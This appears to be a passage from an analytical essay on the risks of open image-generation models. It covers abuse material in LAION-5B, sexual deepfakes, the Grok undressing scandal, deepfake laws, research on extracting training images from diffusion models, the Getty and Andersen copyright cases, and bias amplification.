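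Even so, the suspected images were fewer than one in a million of LAION-5B's more than five billion entries, so they probably explain little of what offenders can do with Stable Diffusion. The IWF's explanation, which Mostaque also gave when he defended the filtering of version 2.0, is that a model that has learned about both children and sexual activity can combine the two. The harm to the children in the original photographs doesn't depend on how much the model learned from those images.

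LAION took its datasets offline after the finding. Its leaders had known that abuse material might be among the links, 404 Media reported, citing their public Discord chats. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, from which it had removed 2,236 links using lists from child protection organisations and Stanford. The new dataset is useful for training new models, but it does not change models already trained on the old one.

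### Misinformation and spam

Spam is the better documented of the other two concerns in the passage. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, 2024) examines more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-made pictures. The pictures drew hundreds of millions of reactions, comments and shares, and one was among the 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. The study covers AI-made pictures in general and does not show how many came from open models.

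The evidence on political misinformation is weaker. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the cases were not meant to deceive anyone, and concluded that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI. The cases came from a journalists' database, which will have missed fakes that nobody recognised. But this evidence includes nothing on the scale of the deepfake models on Civitai.

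An old photograph with a false caption can already mislead people about a war or an election, so a better fake adds only a little harm. A sexual deepfake does its harm through the picture itself, so software that makes convincing pictures of a chosen person adds much more.

### What open models add to existing tools

Photoshop users could put one person's face on another's body long before 2022, and people had been making pornographic deepfake videos since 2017. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for focusing on marginal risk, which is the harm that open models add beyond what people can already do with closed models and older tools. To estimate it, an analyst specifies the threat, then asks how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then examines the evidence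 of added harm and how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse, but they thought open models added considerably to the problem of sexual deepfakes. Later figures from Hawkins and colleagues support this view. Each picture faked by hand takes skill and time, while anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model can make any number of pictures of the same woman.

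The approach can understate risk when developers apply it to one release at a time. If the existing tools include every open model already online, each new model seems to add very little risk, even when the whole series has added a lot. FLUX.1 may have added to the deepfake problem even though Stable Diffusion had been available for two years, since deepfake-related uploads jumped after its release. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to better pictures and cheaper fine-tuning. They could not observe what would have happened without FLUX.1, and uploads were already growing, so the timing suggests but does not prove that FLUX.1 caused the jump.

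The evidence that Kapoor and colleagues ask for is also hard to get when people use a model privately. A lack of recorded harm may only mean that nobody could record it. "No evidence of marginal risk" is therefore a weak reason for publishing weights, though the question of marginal risk is still a fair one.

Defenders of open models can find some support in the same study. Only 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants in the sample were deepfake generators, and 4 per cent had names that advertised sexual content. Most people who adapt the model seem to want something else. That is harder to say of FLUX, since 29 per cent of its variants were deepfake generators.

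### Grok and the role of hosted services

A scandal in January 2026 showed that large-scale abuse does not require open weights. From late December, users of the social network X had been asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, and the results appeared in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in underwear or swimwear, so it is not a count of illegal images and cannot be compared directly with the IWF's figures.

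xAI ran the image model on its own servers and had not published its weights. (In 2024 Grok had used FLUX, but xAI had since replaced it with its own model.) A hosted service with weak safeguards can even be more dangerous than an open model in some respects, because users need no technical knowledge and, on X, had an audience waiting.

Because xAI hosted Grok, it could restrict the image generator after people had misused it. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, and within another week it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Journalists still found ways around the restrictions. British and European regulators opened investigations, and Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The response was late and incomplete, but xAI could change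 the service for all its users at once, which no company can do for the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on private computers.

The Grok case is therefore evidence against the idea that closed models are safe, but not against the idea that open ones are harder to control. A model's safeguards and ease of use largely determine how much abuse it enables at first, while its openness mainly affects whether anyone can stop the abuse later.

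### Whom the law now reaches

The main US law on sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not forbid making such an image of an adult and keeping it private, and it places no duties on the developer of the model used to make it.

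US law goes further for images of children, and prosecutors can charge people who produce AI-made abuse material under child abuse or obscenity laws. But as of March 2026, according to the IWF, no federal law explicitly made it a crime to create or possess a model built to produce such material, and one district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made images.

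The European Union puts more of the burden on companies. Under the AI Act, providers of image generators must mark their output as artificial, and under the Digital Services Act, platforms must act on notices of illegal content. In 2026 EU legislators also agreed to add "nudify" systems to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The prohibitions apply to companies that supply such systems as well as those that use them, and open-source software is not exempt. The ban applies much more clearly to an app built on Stable Diffusion to undress people than to the general-purpose weights the app uses.

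A separate EU directive on child sexual abuse would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed to produce abuse images. Negotiations were still under way in March 2026, and in October the IWF was still urging the EU to act.

The UK has gone furthest in criminalising the tools. People who make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model designed to generate child abuse images face up to five years in prison. This applies to someone who fine-tunes a model for that purpose, even if nobody can link them to a particular picture. It would not normally apply to the developers of Stable Diffusion or FLUX, who did not design their models to generate such images. Sharing sexual deepfakes of adults without consent was already illegal in the UK, and making them without consent has been illegal since February 2026.

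The UK government has also decided to let designated bodies test whether AI models can produce sexual images of children, which is otherwise hard to do without breaking the law. However, the IWF points out that developers have no legal duty to run these tests before they release a model.

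## Training data: copied images and social bias

The passage left open how far diffusion models of images reveal their training data. CompVis, the research group behind the paper, partly answered this a few months later in the model card for Stable Diffusion. It admitted that it had not removed duplicates from the dataset and had seen "some degree of memorization" of images that appeared in it more than once. Memorization means that a model can reproduce a training image almost exactly. The card gave no rate, but by January 2023 two research groups had published measurements.

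### How researchers found the copies

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) studied how often copying happens when no one is trying to cause it. They counted a generated image as a copy if it contained an object, in the foreground or background, that looked identical to one in a training image apart from small changes such as flipping. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of 9,000 images chosen at random from a set of 12 million that the developers had used in the last stages of training. They then used a copy-detection network to find the closest match to each generated image among the 12 million.

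About 170 results, or 1.88 per cent, scored above 0.5 for similarity, and the researchers saw a good deal of copying among them. Often the model had reused only part of a picture, such as the background. None of the results matched the image its caption came from. Some phrases were strong triggers for copying. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", the same sofa appeared about a fifth of the time.

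The true rate could be higher, because the 12 million images were less than 0.6 per cent of the training data. But captions from the training set may trigger copies more often than the prompts people normally write, so 1.88 per cent is only a rough guide to the rate in everyday use.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for the worst case and used a much stricter definition. (One of them was Nicholas Carlini, whose work on GPT-2 the passage cites.) They measured the distance between two pictures a and b as

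ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d ),

where d is the number of values in each picture. The distance runs from 0 for identical pictures to 1, and they counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy.

The researchers began with the 350,000 training images that had the most near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. Diffusion starts from random noise, so the same caption normally gives a different picture every time. When at least ten of the 500 were almost the same, the researchers suspected that the model had memorized a training image, and they compared the pictures with the training data. They found 94 copies with the distance test, and checking by eye brought the total to 109.

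### Why duplicates matter, and why removing them is not enough

One picture among millions has little influence on the weights, because each training step averages over many pictures that would change the weights in different ways. But a picture that occurs hundreds of times repeatedly pushes the weights in the same direction. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates, though they had searched only among heavily duplicated images. Somepalli and colleagues found that the training images in their closest matches occurred 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random training image.

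Duplication cannot be the whole explanation. Somepalli and colleagues also trained small diffusion models on a few hundred or a few thousand pictures, and these models plainly copied their training images even though the data probably contained no duplicates. But when they generated 100,000 pictures with the latent diffusion paper's own ImageNet model, they found no significant copying. That model is similar to Stable Diffusion in method and size, so the method itself does not make copying inevitable. Somepalli and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion copies because of a combination of text prompts, very uneven repetition in the data, and training long enough to overfit some of the images.

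Model size may matter as well. Nasr and colleagues repeated their attack on Imagen, a larger model that Google had kept private, and extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. They also tried to extract images unlike anything else in the training data. Imagen reproduced three of 500, and removing duplicates would not have protected those three because each occurred only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

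In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from three later systems, Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and the closed service Midjourney v4, with far less computation than the earlier attack. Webster also described "template verbatims", which reproduce most of a training image but vary part of it. Simply comparing whole images can miss these copies, and models still produce them after developers remove duplicates from the training data.

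The passage favours diffusion models over GANs for their coverage of the data, but Nasr and colleagues found that diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs in tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled pictures. They also tested how well an attacker could tell whether a given picture had been in the training set. With false alarms held at 1 per cent, the attack recognised 7 per cent of the training pictures for a poor model and nearly all of them for a good one. Nasr and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may produce better pictures partly because they memorize more. If so, better models will tend to be less private unless developers take specific steps to prevent it.

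### What a low rate means for the person in the picture

The 109 images are fewer than one in a million of the 160 million that Nasr and colleagues counted as Stable Diffusion's training set. Someone who generates landscapes may never see a copied image. But an average over all images is a poor measure of the risk to a particular person, which depends on what the model generates when somebody types that person's name.

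In their main example, Nasr and colleagues entered "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, and Stable Diffusion produced a nearly exact copy of a photograph of her from the training data. The picture came from Wikipedia, so the copy revealed nothing private. Such copying would be much more serious with a picture that had reached the web by mistake, and LAION's collection includes medical photographs of several patients who never meant to publish them. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58 per cent of the images the researchers extracted.

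The practical danger is still limited. An attacker has to know roughly what to ask for, and *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier attacks relied on help such as captions, access to the training set or large-scale filtering. An attacker who already has the training set does not need the model to see its images. The risk is greater when the data are private, or when the original image has disappeared from the web but the weights still circulate.

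Fine-tuned models come closer to that situation, since people often train them on a small set of photographs that they do not publish. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) studies an attacker who downloads a fine-tuned model and its base model, then tries to recover the pictures used for fine-tuning. The paper assumes by default that the attacker knows the captions, which uploaders sometimes publish, but it finds that an attacker can also partly recover them from the model. A person whose photographs were used without permission to train a deepfake model could therefore be exposed by both the fakes and recovered copies of the originals.

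The strict definition of copying also excludes much that matters to privacy. Stable Diffusion can draw a recognisable Barack Obama without reproducing any one photograph. Nasr and colleagues did not count such a picture as memorized, but they acknowledge that it can still harm the person's privacy.

### Copyright in the courts

The passage left out copyright, which overlaps with privacy less than it may seem to, because the person in a photograph usually does not own the rights to it. The Lotz picture had a Creative Commons licence that allowed anyone to copy it if they gave credit, so a generated copy without credit may break the licence but reveals nothing private. Copying a patient's photograph could violate privacy but not copyright, if the hospital owned the copyright and had agreed to the use but the patient had not.

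The main lawsuits are about copyright and trade marks. Of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted, 35 per cent carried an explicit notice restricting their use. Most of the rest had no notice but may still have been protected.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London for training on millions of its pictures. Getty dropped much of its case before the end of the trial because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the UK, and Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced the allegedly infringing pictures. Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" and that people imported them into the UK by downloading them. Under UK law, an article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

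In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice accepted half of this argument. She held that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage, so distributing the model over the internet did not in itself shield Stability AI from the claim. But she also held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, if only briefly. She rejected Getty's argument that copying during training was enough, because the model's weights contained only patterns learned from the pictures and had never stored the pictures themselves.

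According to the evidence on storage, LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of Stable Diffusion 1 fit into a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. The weights therefore cannot hold all the training images. They could still hold some, and the experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures nearly identical to ones in its training data.

The judge did not have to resolve that tension, because Getty did not claim that the weights contained copies of its photographs, and there was no evidence that the model had memorized any of them. A photographer who could extract their own picture from the weights would have a stronger case than Getty had, but would still have to persuade a court that if the model can reproduce a picture, the weights contain it.

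Getty won part of its trade mark claim, which concerned generated pictures that carried its watermarks. The research on duplicates would lead one to expect these watermarks, since Getty puts the same mark on every picture it displays.

The copyright ruling may be overturned on appeal. In a further High Court of Justice ruling in December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new and reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

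US courts are more likely to settle whether training itself infringes copyright. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which began in January 2023, a group of artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge has set a hearing for 29 September 2027 on whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. There is no trial date. In a separate Californian case, the car photography company Evox Productions accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

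The courts in these cases will not decide what developers owe the people in the pictures. If the artists win, developers may have to pay for licences, but a photographer's licence gives the subject no say in how the picture is used.

### Does the model misrepresent its data?

A biased image generator may reproduce the bias in its training data or exaggerate it, an effect researchers call amplification. In the passage, Rombach and colleagues raised the possibility that a latent diffusion model's autoencoder could add further distortion.

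The developers were fairly frank about bias in the data. The model card states that CompVis trained Stable Diffusion on images with mainly English descriptions, that white and Western cultures "are often set as the default", and that the model works much worse with prompts in other languages. The card gives a plausible cause for the bias in the model's output, but it includes no figures and does not compare the output with the training images, so it does not show whether the model made the bias worse.

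Suppose that 70 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures are men, and that 90 per cent of the results for the prompt "a photo of an engineer" show men. The model seems to have amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points. The effect on women is larger than that figure suggests, because their share has fallen by two thirds, from 30 per cent to 10.

However, the two percentages may not be comparable, because people who write captions may mention an engineer's sex mainly when it seems unusual to them. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures of engineers, 700 of men and 300 of women, and that 225 captions say "female engineer" but only 25 say "male engineer". The other 750 captions just say "engineer", and 675 of those pictures, or 90 per cent, show men. A model that learned the link between captions and pictures perfectly would then produce 90 per cent men for the prompt "engineer",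 without amplifying any bias in its training data.

The cause of the lopsided results affects the remedy, though it doesn't excuse the product, since users see the same results either way. If the captions are responsible, developers can rewrite them or add detail to users' prompts, but better captions will not be enough if the model exaggerates whatever is most common. Guidance is one plausible cause of such exaggeration because it reduces variety. To separate the two explanations, an audit would have to compare prompts with training captions of the same kind and repeat the test at several levels of guidance.

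The autoencoder needs a different test. Rombach and colleagues measured how well theirs rebuilds photographs, and it did much better than earlier ones. With compression by a factor of four in each direction, they report an FID of 0.58 between the rebuilt pictures and the originals, compared with 32.01 for the first DALL-E's autoencoder, which compressed by a factor of eight. But Stable Diffusion also compresses by a factor of eight and, according to its model card, loses some information. An average over a whole collection could also hide larger errors for some groups of people.

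The autoencoder is unlikely to explain a shift from 70 to 90 per cent men, because it rebuilds one picture at a time and would have to turn many women into men. It is more likely to damage fine detail, such as small faces in a crowd or the texture of hair and skin, and the damage might be uneven if some groups were rare in its own training data. Researchers can check this without generating new images by passing photographs of different groups through the encoder and decoder and comparing the errors. To test whether the compressed format also changes what the diffusion network learns, they would have to train one model on pixels and another on latents, using the same pictures and captions, and compare the people in the images they generate.
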